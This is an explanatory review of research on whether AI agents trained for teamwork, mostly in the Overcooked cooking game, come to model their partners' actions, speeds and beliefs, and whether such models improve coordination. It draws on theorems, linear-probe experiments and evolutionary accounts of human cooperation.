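# Whether training AI systems for teamwork gives them accurate models of other agents and of people, and whether such models make them coordinate reliably

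## What is a model of a teammate, and when does a team need one?

A partner model is information inside one agent that predicts something about a teammate, such as what it will do next, how good it is at its job, or what it knows and wants. People form such models all the time. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, give the example of a group project among classmates who have never met. To divide the work well, the group must learn who can write the code and who should give the presentation. Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to work with one another or with people want to know whether those systems form similar models, and whether the models improve the teamwork.

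### Agents, policies and shared rewards

In this field, an agent is an AI system that observes a situation and chooses actions over many steps. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action. In reinforcement learning, an agent acquires its policy by trial and error. It acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent gets no demonstrations of the task, and nobody teaches it about its teammates unless the designers add a separate training goal for that.

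A language model agent is a large language model that acts through tools and messages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the work and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. The model's training text contains a great deal about how people behave, so unlike a small network trained from scratch in a game, the agent has some material for modeling a partner before it meets one.

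Most of the experiments use common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. No player can gain at another's expense, so only coordination can fail. Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described a general form for problems with several decision-makers, the multiagent Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the next situation from everybody's actions together, along with a reward. The catch for each agent lies in the word "together". Suppose an agent considers action *a* while its partner may take any action *b*. Write Q(*a*, *b*) for the reward the pair can expect from that combination, and P(*b* | H) for the probability of *b* given the history H that the agent has observed. Then the value of *a* is

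Σ P(*b* | H) × Q(*a*, *b*), summed over the partner's possible actions *b*.

The term P(*b* | H) is the simplest form of partner model. An agent that gets this term wrong can choose badly even if it understands the task perfectly.

Errors of this kind do more harm in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch that guarantees 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, where both players receive the same score, the AI picks the branch worth 8 points if its human partner plays the best reply. The partner plays something else, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

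### Four things a partner model may hold

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property of that agent. The standard for accuracy depends on which property the model predicts.

A model of a partner's next action can be tested by comparing its predictions with what the partner then did. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with the extra task of predicting the next state of its environment. Because that state depends partly on the partner's move, the researchers could derive a prediction of whether the partner would go up, down, left or right or stay put. Random guessing would be right one time in five, and the agent's predictions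 of AI partners were well above that throughout an episode. (Chance is a lenient standard if the partner spends half its time standing still, because always predicting "stay" would then be right half the time.) Carroll and colleagues used a finer measure, cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. With six possible actions, a model that gives each the same probability scores about 1.79 in natural logarithms, and a perfect model scores 0. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

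Even predicting a teammate's actions one step ahead can be useful. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives an example from a cooking game. A soup is ready, and the agent predicts that the human will deliver it, so the agent starts on the onions for the next pot instead of going to deliver the same soup.

**The partner's abilities.** A teammate may be quick at one job and slow at another. Mon-Williams and colleagues built partners that had to pause for a set number of time steps between actions, with separate pauses for preparing ingredients and for serving, and did not tell the agent how long the pauses were. To test whether the agent had learned this, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover a property, here the partner's speed, from the numbers in a network's internal memory. They trained the probes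 on some recordings of the agent's memory, tested them on others, and compared them with a baseline trained on random data. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than the baseline, as expected, because the agent had not yet seen its partner do anything. Success later in the episode shows that the memory contains information about speed, but not that the policy uses it, so the researchers also checked whether partners spent more of their time on the job they were faster at.

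**The partner's knowledge and goals.** Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from these. The classic test is the false-belief test, best known in the version with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Sally's belief has to be false because, if the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed. Children under four mostly name the box.

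An accurate model of a partner's knowledge has to match what the partner believes, even where the partner is mistaken. Researchers can ask a language model what its partner believes, but with a small game-playing network that doesn't use language, they have to probe its internal states or observe its behaviour. Inferences about goals are easier to score, because an experimenter who assigned the partner a goal can check the agent's inference against it. An agent that answers questions about its partner well may still not act well on the answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to answer literal theory of mind and the ability to act on the answers functional theory of mind.

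**The partner's model of you.** Teammates also form expectations about an agent, and the agent may need to predict them. Albrecht and Stone call this recursive reasoning ("I believe that you believe that I believe...") and cite models of it from as early as 1986. The order of theory of mind is the number of layers of belief, so "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is first-order and "Anne thinks that Sally thinks so" is second-order. Carroll and colleagues observed that some of their agents would carry soup out of a small kitchen by only one route, even when a person was standing in the way, and that people learned to keep clear. An agent that accurately modelled its partner's expectations would take such learning into account. Some of their agents trained with an imitation of human play, but they could not learn to do this from it because the imitation never adapted to its partner.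 Researchers can test whether an agent models its partner's expectations by asking second-order belief questions, or by checking whether it behaves differently towards a partner who has had time to learn its habits.

An agent can have one of these models and lack the rest. For example, a network can learn that someone walking towards a stove will probably take another step towards it, without learning why the person is going there. So a claim that an agent "models its partner" means little unless we know which property the experimenters measured.

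### Overcooked

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built the version that researchers adopted. According to Zhang and colleagues, more than 700 papers use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

Two cooks share a small grid kitchen with counters, pots, a serving area and unlimited supplies of onions and dishes. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with what is in front of it, for instance by putting an onion on a counter. The cooks must put three onions in a pot and let them cook for 20 time steps. One of them then puts the soup in a dish and serves it, which gives both players 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can, for 400 time steps in Carroll and colleagues' experiments. *Collaborating with Humans without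 Human Data* (2021) uses tomato soup, and other details vary between versions, but both players still get the same reward for each delivery.

The five standard kitchens make different demands:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to different equipment, so that a sensible pair divides the work accordingly.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, on which cooks going opposite ways block each other.
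- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is easy to miss, passing onions across the central counter instead of carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. The pair would do best if the human fetched the onion and the AI delivered the soup, but the human reaches for a dish. An AI that plans as though its partner were optimal expects the human to fetch the onion, so it keeps heading for its own dish dispenser. Both cooks are then fetching dishes for one soup, and the other pot still needs an onion.

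The game tests models of a partner's actions and abilities fairly well but models of a partner's knowledge hardly at all, because both cooks see the whole kitchen and there is almost nothing that one knows and the other does not. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that many failures with new partners occur because the partner's habits lead the agent into situations it never met in training, where it may just stand in a corner. A poor score with a stranger is therefore weak evidence of a poor partner model. Their revised game restricts how far each cook can see, so that one may know the current recipe while the other does not, and adds channels for communication. Learning methods of the time failed at this version. By November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had used language models to write and refine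 policies as computer programs. On all six kitchens tried, these programs worked well with programs from separate runs that they had never played with.

### Four routes to coordination

A team can also coordinate without any of its members modelling the others. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) shows why. Two friends want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and neither cares which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise.

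The first friend might use a partner model. If she thinks the other will choose Luigi's with probability *p*, then going to Luigi's is worth *p* to her and going to Fabio's is worth 1 − *p*. If she knows that he picks Luigi's nine times in ten, she can go there and expect to meet him that often. But if he decides by tossing a coin, a perfectly accurate model of him gives *p* = ½, and she does no better than she would without a model. Accuracy helps only when the partner's behavior has some regularity and knowing it changes what one should do.

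A convention solves the problem without requiring knowledge of the particular teammate. The philosopher David Lewis analyzed a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the right, that persists because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others conform. When a phone call drops, both people get a busy signal if they both redial, and nothing happens if they both wait. A custom that the original caller rings back solves this even for strangers. Lewis's definition does require each person to expect the others to conform, but that is an expectation about the whole population. AI agents that train only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, also settle into conventions, which a newcomer has no way of knowing.

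The friends could also send a message such as "Luigi's at eight." Messages need a common language and a recipient who acts on them, but the sender does not have to predict where the other would have gone. People often use messages to set up a convention. Chirra and colleagues mention casual football players who agree before a game who will play in goal, and players of the cooperative card game Hanabi who agree beforehand how to interpret hints.

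Finally, a boss or a fixed protocol can determine what everyone does. Drivers at a crossing can follow the traffic light without modeling one another. The benchmark *DuoCook* (2026) is an extreme case, a cooking game in which one AI model controls both cooks. It tests planning and the division of work, but a high score isn't evidence of a partner model because there is no independent partner to model.

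Only the first of the four routes requires a partner model, though in practice the routes mix. A manager who assigns jobs by talent needs to know who is good at what, and the agent in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment was in this position because it could dictate its partner's job. A team most needs a partner model when none of the other routes is available. Albrecht and Stone call modelling a key requirement for effective collaboration where there are no protocols for coordination or communication, but they note that some learning methods achieve coordination without modelling others.

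There are therefore two separate questions: whether training for teamwork gives AI systems accurate partner models, and whether such models make them coordinate reliably. A probe might recover a partner's speed from the memory of an agent whose policy ignores that speed, and two drivers can pass safely on a narrow road while knowing nothing about each other.

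## Why might training for teamwork produce accurate models of others?

If an agent can earn more reward by knowing something about its partner, reinforcement learning should push it toward learning that, even if its designers never asked for a partner model. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The team's reward depends on what the partner does as well as on what the agent does.
2. Partners differ in ways that the agent cannot see when they meet, such as how fast they are at each job.
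3. The agent's best action depends on this difference.
4. So an agent that infers the difference from its partner's behavior earns more than one that does not, and training favors policies that make the inference.

The last step holds only if the partner's behavior reveals the difference early enough to be useful, the agent remembers what it saw, and the training procedure finds a policy that uses that information.

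### What is it worth to know a partner?

Call the partner's hidden property its type, z, and let Q(a, z) be the reward that the agent can expect from action a with a partner of type z. Knowing the type is worth

E_z[max_a Q(a, z)] − max_a E_z[Q(a, z)],

where E_z is the average over the partners the agent may meet. In the left-hand term, the agent learns the type and then picks the best action for it. In the right-hand term, it has to pick one action for everybody. Decision theorists call the difference the value of information.

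Suppose that half of all partners are fast at chopping and half are fast at serving, and that the agent decides which job its partner does. The right assignment yields 10 soups and the wrong one 4. An agent that knows its partner's type always gets 10. Without that knowledge, it is right half the time whichever job it assigns and averages 7, so knowing the type adds 3 soups on average.

If every partner is a fast chopper, the value falls to zero, because an agent that always assigns chopping gets 10 soups without observing its partner. The value is also zero if one action is best for every type. For example, the agent might stand next to the serving window while the partner has a long walk to it. Assigning the partner to chop then yields 10 soups with a fast chopper and 6 with a fast server, while assigning it to serve yields 3 and 5. The team's score still depends heavily on the partner's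 type, but the agent gains nothing by learning it because chopping is the better assignment for both.

There are intermediate cases too. If nine partners in ten are fast choppers, always assigning chopping yields 9.4 soups on average, and perfect knowledge adds only 0.6. A rough partner model may then add nothing at all. Say the agent guesses the type correctly 80% of the time. Acting on the guess yields 8.8 soups, a clear improvement on 7 when the types are equally common, but worse than the 9.4 that the agent gets by ignoring its guess when most partners are choppers. This matters for learning, because a network usually has to pass through rough models on the way to accurate ones, and training does not strengthen a model that has yet to raise the score. (Some partners may be easier to recognize than others, which would give training somewhere to start.)

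The agent also does better the sooner it works out its partner's type. If it guesses for a fraction f of the episode before working out the type, it can expect about 10 − 3f soups, assuming the pair loses no soups by switching jobs. That is 8.5 soups if it works out the type halfway through, and 7 if it does so only at the end or has no memory in which to collect evidence.

So the argument applies when training partners vary, the agent has memory and enough time to observe them, and its best choice depends on which partner it has. Mon-Williams and colleagues designed their Overcooked experiment to test conditions like these.

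### When must an agent remember who its partner is?

If information about a partner has positive value, a model of that partner would help an agent score well, but a successful agent need not have one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, success does require a model of this kind. The agent in the paper acts in one of several hidden "domains", which look the same but respond differently to its actions. The paper contains no teammates, but a partner's type can be treated as the domain, provided that the type stays fixed during the episode and the partner otherwise reacts only to what is visible.

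The theorem concerns a situation that every good policy reaches in both domains, and in which the good actions for one domain are all bad for the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both domains must have different memory contents in that situation depending on the domain. In the soup example, an agent whose memory is the same for both types of partner assigns chopping to each type with the same probability q. On average, it falls short of the best score by 6(1 − q) soups with a fast chopper and by 6q with a fast server. These shortfalls add up to 6, so at least one is 3 or more. An agent that falls short by less than 3 soups with each type must therefore have memory that differs between the types. The general threshold is half the difference in value between good and bad actions, scaled down if the situation is unlikely or comes late.

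Yamin and colleagues tried this in a small maze, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In some episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent cannot see whether they are. When the agent first reached the fork, a linear probe of its internal state was 48% accurate (about chance) at identifying whether the actions were swapped. After the agent had entered an arm and come back, the probe was 97% to 100% accurate for agents with some form of memory, and 50% accurate for an agent without.

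The theorem applies to agents that succeed, and training doesn't always produce one. The agent without memory reached its goal in only 19% of episodes, although picking an arm at random and sticking to it would have given 50%. Contradictory feedback at the fork kept it from settling on either arm, and it often wavered there until time ran out. Agents with memory reached the goal in 75% to 88% of episodes. An agent with memory that also received the hidden setting as an input reached it in only 78%, so at least part of the shortfall probably came from the difficulty of training such networks rather than the difficulty of inferring the setting.

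The theorem also allows an agent to represent two domains identically in memory if the same actions are good in both. For example, an agent that only has to decide who chops need not distinguish a partner who pauses for two steps from one who pauses for three, as long as both should be assigned to chopping.

### Do world models include the partner?

A better-known theorem gives a stronger conclusion under stronger assumptions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The environment has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, its rules never change, and the agent sees everything. The goals consist of up to n subgoals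 in sequence, and the agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can reconstruct each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.05 at depth 201.

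In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on some fraction of pushes. One goal is to push it ten times and have it open at most k times, and the other is to have it open more than k times in ten pushes. The agent's first move commits it to one goal, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. As the experimenter raises k step by step, the agent switches goals near the number of openings that is typical for that door, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from the switching point. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only one-step goals can be perfect at them without its policy revealing anything useful about the probabilities. When they tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions, the average error in the estimates shrank with goal depth at about the predicted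 rate, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

Now let part of the environment be a partner who takes action b with probability P(b | s). Write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the rules of the game. What the agent faces is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the partner's possible actions b.

If the partner has fixed habits and reacts only to what is visible, the game and partner together satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the environment, so a sufficiently general agent must contain accurate information about the combination. Somebody who knows the rules can often infer the partner's habits from that information, because in a game like Overcooked, where the partner stands next reveals most moves. However, the theorem does not require the agent to distinguish between two of the partner's actions that have the same effect, and the partner's reasons for acting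 do not appear in the equation.

Team training departs from these assumptions in several ways. The theorem covers agents with many goals, but an agent that trains only to deliver soup has one. The proof needs only a small set of goals, but they are of the ten-pushes kind, and cooking soup doesn't include them. Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees everything, whereas a stranger's type is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed that assumption and allowed agents to randomize, but it still requires the environment's rules to stay the same over time.

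A partner who learns changes those rules. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues treat this as a basic flaw in applying standard reinforcement learning to groups, since the agent improves its policy using data from partners who have since changed. A learning partner is also predicting the agent, so each forms beliefs about the other's beliefs, and this recursion has no natural end. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can each see where the other is walking, step aside, and end up in each other's way again.

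Meulemans and colleagues' solution requires what game theorists call a grain of truth, which means that the possibilities the agent considers must include the true account of the whole situation, with both learners in it. If they do, an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability comes to predict correctly even while its partner is changing. Meulemans and colleagues proved that idealized agents, which consider every computable universe, can meet this condition. A small network that has encountered only partners with fixed habits is far from that ideal. The world-model theorem therefore applies fairly well to a partner who never changes, but it gives no assurance about one who is also learning.

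### How much accuracy does the reward pay for?

Even where theorems show that an agent must model its partner, they show only that it must make the distinctions its tasks require. As Nayebi (2026) writes in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, "Necessity is task-relative." Nayebi studied agents that bet on future events and do well on average, though not necessarily at every task. If such an agent's memory treats two histories alike when they call for opposite bets, and neither bet is close to a coin flip, the agent must lose on at least one of them. Good average performance therefore rules out most such mix-ups, but it doesn't require the agent to distinguish histories that call for the same bet.

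Suppose a soup is ready, and an agent has to bet on whether its partner will serve it. The best bet is the same whether the partner serves 60% or 90% of the time, so the agent can bet perfectly without telling these partners apart. Nayebi proved that, in general, the underlying probabilities can't be recovered even from perfect bets of this simple kind. They can be recovered if the agent has to compare the partner with alternatives of different reliability. With ten alternatives whose reliability is spaced evenly between 0 and 1, perfect choices are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 (root-mean-square error). With one alternative, the guarantee is only 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

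In a kitchen, an agent that sometimes has to walk two steps to serve the soup itself, and sometimes twelve, needs a better estimate of whether its partner will serve it than an agent that always faces the same walk. Training therefore has to include varied decisions as well as varied partners to produce accurate models. If developers train future language model agents on many kinds of teamwork, those agents will face more varied decisions than a soup-making network does.

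An agent can sometimes predict others accurately without inferring anything about them. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent can predict similar agents from its own behavior. This works extremely well in self-play, where the agent's own policy is already an accurate model of its partner, so training doesn't reward it for learning to predict agents that behave differently.

### Where understanding is enough, and where it isn't

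The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding as one of four capabilities that cooperation depends on, alongside communication, commitment and institutions. It defines an agent as having understanding if the agent adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the behavior of others, or the causes of that behavior, such as beliefs and preferences. This definition covers predictions that are only implicit in a policy, including those learned by trial and error. By this standard, an agent that always makes room for a slow partner may understand that partner without separately representing the partner's slowness.

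Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the value of understanding others with two researchers who each choose between problems C and D. The first gets 1 if they choose the same problem, −0.1 if she alone chooses C, and 0 if she alone chooses D. The second prefers C whatever she does. If she knows this, she also chooses C, and both get 1. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose either, she expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so she chooses D. She then gets 0 and he gets 0.5.

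In the Stag Hunt, a player needs to predict what the other will do, as well as know what the other prefers. Two hunters get 1 each if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for it alone gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 0. Even if each knows that the other would like the stag best, going for it makes sense only if the other is more than about 55% likely to do the same, and the other hunter faces the same calculation. A message such as "stag" can help them coordinate, because a hunter who sends it and expects to be believed does better by going for the stag.

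Dafoe and colleagues also explain why an agent might learn about its partner's goals and beliefs as well as its actions. Knowing what a partner would do in every situation would be enough for cooperation, but there are far too many situations to observe. An agent that works out the causes of behavior can predict what its partner will do in situations it has never seen. Training may therefore favor models of goals and beliefs, but only if it includes enough new situations for models of actions alone to fail.

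### The evolutionary parallel

Researchers have long debated whether human social intelligence arose in a similar way. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) presents the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that early humans at some point could no longer get enough food alone and had to forage together. Under this hypothesis, foraging together posed problems like the Stag Hunt, and better coordinators and communicators found partners more often.

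In one experiment, each of two chimpanzees had some mediocre food that it would lose if it left, and then better food appeared that the pair could get only by working together. When a partner was present, the chimpanzees went straight for the better food about 90% of the time. They hardly ever communicated or checked what the partner was doing, even when they only had to look around a barrier. Tomasello and colleagues think this makes sense for wild chimpanzees, which hunt monkeys as an extra source of food. A chimpanzee that abandons its walk to a fig tree for a failed hunt loses little. If setting off is nearly always the best choice, there is little to gain from modeling the partner. They think early humans had more to lose from a failed hunt, so it became worthwhile to establish that both partners would take part and that both knew it.

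Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello called a related idea the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed collaboration, communication and teaching. They contrasted it with the "Machiavellian" account, which goes back to Nicholas Humphrey and holds that competition within the group drives social intelligence. They argued that competition might explain the large brains of other primates, but that human cooperation required something new. The review *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that monkey and ape societies are themselves cooperative, for instance as a defense against predators, and that a special explanation for one species should be a last resort. The two accounts may also be hard to separate. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated the evolution of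 small neural networks that faced dilemmas of cooperation. Selection favored greater intelligence, and intelligent strategies then selected for still more of it in a Machiavellian arms race.

Another objection, from *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, is that natural selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits, so the benefits people now get from cooperation do not explain why the capacity for it first evolved. Machine learning has the same difficulty when a rough model of a partner does not yet raise the score. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) discuss Kristen Hawkes's rival proposal that cooperative skills began with infants who had to win care and attention from several adults.

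Tomasello and colleagues' account relies on partner choice, in which poor collaborators get left out. This is an important difference from typical AI training, where the designers assign the partners and an agent that reads its partners badly keeps getting new ones.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could remove the need for theories that credit social complexity for advanced cognition, since a lone agent needs a world model even for simple navigation tasks. That may be right for planning and imagination in general, but a lone navigator's world model contains nothing about other minds, so it can't explain where models of partners come from.

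### Does it take a team?

The value-of-information formula doesn't require the reward to be shared. Q(a, z) is the agent's own reward, and z can be a rival's strategy as well as a teammate's. *Trust and Cooperation* says that in evolution, too, it helps to predict other agents "whether they are potential cooperative partners, enemies, or prey."

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained self-interested agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They trained one agent against a wide range of simple fixed strategies without telling it which one it was facing. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a 100-round episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one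 against it. The new agent learned to extort a larger share of the reward from the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt.

In the full experiment, agents spent half their episodes against fixed strategies and half against other learners, and they ended up cooperating. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or, in a separate test, told each agent whom it was facing, the agents ended up in mutual defection. So variety among the other players mattered here too, and the agents did not need a common reward to cooperate. Telling agents whom they faced left them all worse off, which shows a limit of the formula, since it assumes that the other player does not respond to what the agent knows.

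Shared reward should still make teammates easier to read than rivals. Dafoe and colleagues note that agents with conflicting interests may misrepresent their preferences, whereas a partner in a common-payoff game normally has nothing to gain by misleading the agent. But an agent that has only dealt with teammates has had no practice with anyone who was trying to fool it.

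## Do models of partners form when only team success is rewarded?

Mon-Williams and colleagues tested the argument directly in Overcooked. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, to cook with partners whose speeds it could not see. The network had no component for modeling others. It was rewarded for delivering soup and not for predicting what its partner would do, so any partner model it formed had to come from learning to deliver soup.

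### The agent and its partners

The agent's memory was a list of 128 numbers, which the network updated at every time step from what the agent could see. Training lasted 15 million time steps. For the first 5 million, the agent also earned a gradually shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and cooking them. The researchers therefore rewarded a little more than team success, but the bonus had nothing to do with knowing the partner.

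Each partner combined two networks, one that put ingredients in the pot and one that served the soup. The researchers trained these beforehand and froze them, so the partners never adapted to the agent. In training, they drew the partner's pause for each job independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps. In testing, they drew the pauses from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps. The agent always paused for two steps. Besides the usual moves, it had an action that set which job its partner was doing.

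When the researchers made the agent faster, training settled on a policy that ignored the partner's properties, but when they made it slower, it struggled to learn an effective policy at all. The first result fits the value-of-information argument, since an agent that can do nearly everything alone gains little by knowing what its partner is good at. So the incentive to model a partner can easily disappear, even in an experiment designed to create it.

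Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One had no memory, one had a memory but trained with a single partner, and one trained with the full range of partners but could not set their jobs. With new partners, the main agent scored higher than the first two. It also divided the work better than they did, in that the time a partner spent on a job correlated more strongly with how much the partner's speeds favored that job.

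These partners differed from the training partners only in speed, because they used the same two job networks. For each kitchen, the researchers trained five copies of the agent from different random starting points and tested the one that scored best. The results therefore show that training an agent to make soup can lead it to adapt to its partner's speed, but not how often such training has that effect.

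### What a linear probe reads

To find out whether the agent's memory contained the partner's speeds, the researchers trained linear probes on it. For each possible speed *k*, a probe of this kind computes a score

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ,

where *h* is the list of 128 numbers, *w*ₖ is a list of 128 weights and *b*ₖ is a constant. The probe's answer is the speed with the highest score. If the seventeenth number in memory tends to be high when the partner is slow at serving, training gives that number a large weight in the scores for slow speeds. Since the probe can only weight and add, it can't do much inference of its own, so when it succeeds, the information must already be in the memory in a fairly accessible form.

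The researchers recorded 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchens. They averaged the agent's memory from the start of an episode up to a given time, then trained one probe to predict from this average how fast the partner prepared ingredients and another to predict how fast it served. They trained the probes on 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner and tested them on the other four. The accuracy measure accounted for how far off wrong answers were. Accuracy started at the level of the random baseline and rose as the agent saw more of its partner.

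However, the probes' accuracy rose for all three agents with a memory, including the one that had trained with a single partner. That agent had never needed to tell partners apart, but its memory presumably held traces of what it had seen, and a slow partner looks different from a fast one. Some of the probes' success therefore requires only a memory and a view of the kitchen. The main agent had the highest accuracy, and its margin over the agent with one training partner is better evidence of a learned partner model.

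The random baseline doesn't account for this free information, because it replaced the agent's memory with random numbers. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes a framework for studying how language models represent future choices, treats it as essential to also try reconstructing the property from the network's inputs. In the kitchen, that could mean training a probe on the recent positions of both cooks. If it did as well as a probe on the agent's memory, the memory probe would show nothing beyond what those positions already reveal. Another control, from Hewitt and Liang, trains the same probe on randomized labels, which helps separate what the network encodes from what the probe can learn by itself, as *Excess Separability* (2026) explains in its review of such methods.

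### Why did the agent without influence encode so little?

The paper's title says that partner modeling emerges "only when it matters". The main evidence comes from the agent that met the full range of partners but could not set their jobs. Probes recovered less about partners from its memory than from any other recurrent agent's, including the one trained with a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that being able to influence the partner creates the pressure to model it.

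The incentive to distinguish partners doesn't fully explain this ranking. The agent with one training partner had no such incentive, yet its memory contained more about partners than the memory of the agent without influence. Some other difference between the two agents must have contributed.

One possible explanation is that the agents saw different things during training. The agent with one training partner could still set its partner's job. For the agent without influence, the researchers set the job by a schedule, and the appendix says they switched it "halfway through training". They say they did this so the agent could remember its partner's ability at both jobs, which makes sense only if they mean halfway through each episode. In a 400-step episode, the agent would then have seen its partner do only one job for the first 200 steps. Because the researchers drew the two speeds independently,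 the agent's memory could not have contained its partner's speed at the other job during that time. An agent that sets the jobs can switch its partner between them from the start.

Results from the end of the episode suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Mon-Williams and colleagues also made two-dimensional maps of the agents' memories, averaged over the last 50 steps and colored by the difference between the partner's two speeds. By then, the agent without influence had seen its partner do both jobs, but its map still showed the least structure. However, its observations of the first job were about 150 steps old, and an agent that can't use such information has little reason to retain it. Training with many different partners may also have taught this agent to ignore differences between them that didn't affect its own choices. The agent with one training partner had never encountered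 such differences, so it had not learned to ignore them.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a fairly simple experiment, playing the same recorded episodes to all the trained networks and then probing their memories. If the agent without influence still encoded the least, differences in what the agents saw could not be the reason. A low score on a linear probe, however, would show only that the information isn't there in linear form. Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading is that both the incentive and the evidence contributed.

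Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment with "blind" agents suggests that control over the partner's job isn't essential. These agents saw only their own square, including their position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Partners differed in how often they acted at random, but they always had the job of preparing ingredients. The agent could therefore adapt only by changing its own work, for example by preparing more ingredients itself when its partner was incompetent. With new partners, blind agents trained with many partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for blind agents without memory.

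The last figure is weak evidence about partner models, because an agent that sees only its own square needs memory to know much about the kitchen at all. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is stronger evidence, but it could also arise because an agent that trains with erratic partners may learn a cautious routine that works tolerably with everyone, without working out whom it is with. If the blind agents did adapt to each partner, as Mon-Williams and colleagues believe, then what matters is whether an agent's best action depends on its partner, and giving the agent power over the partner's job is one way to create that dependence.

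### Does the policy use the information?

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that information a probe can read may not affect what the network does. *Before the Choice* cites Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that probes can be highly accurate even for properties a network doesn't need for its task.

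The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image-processing networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could accurately read the count from activity at the objects' positions, but swapping in other activity there didn't change the network's answer. The same kind of swap did change the answer in the middle layers, where probes recovered little about the count.

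In the kitchen, the division of work gives some evidence that the agent used information about its partners. It chose jobs based on its memory and the current view, and its choices varied with the speeds of partners it had never met. So something related to speed affected its choices, but it is not known whether this was the same information that the probes detected.

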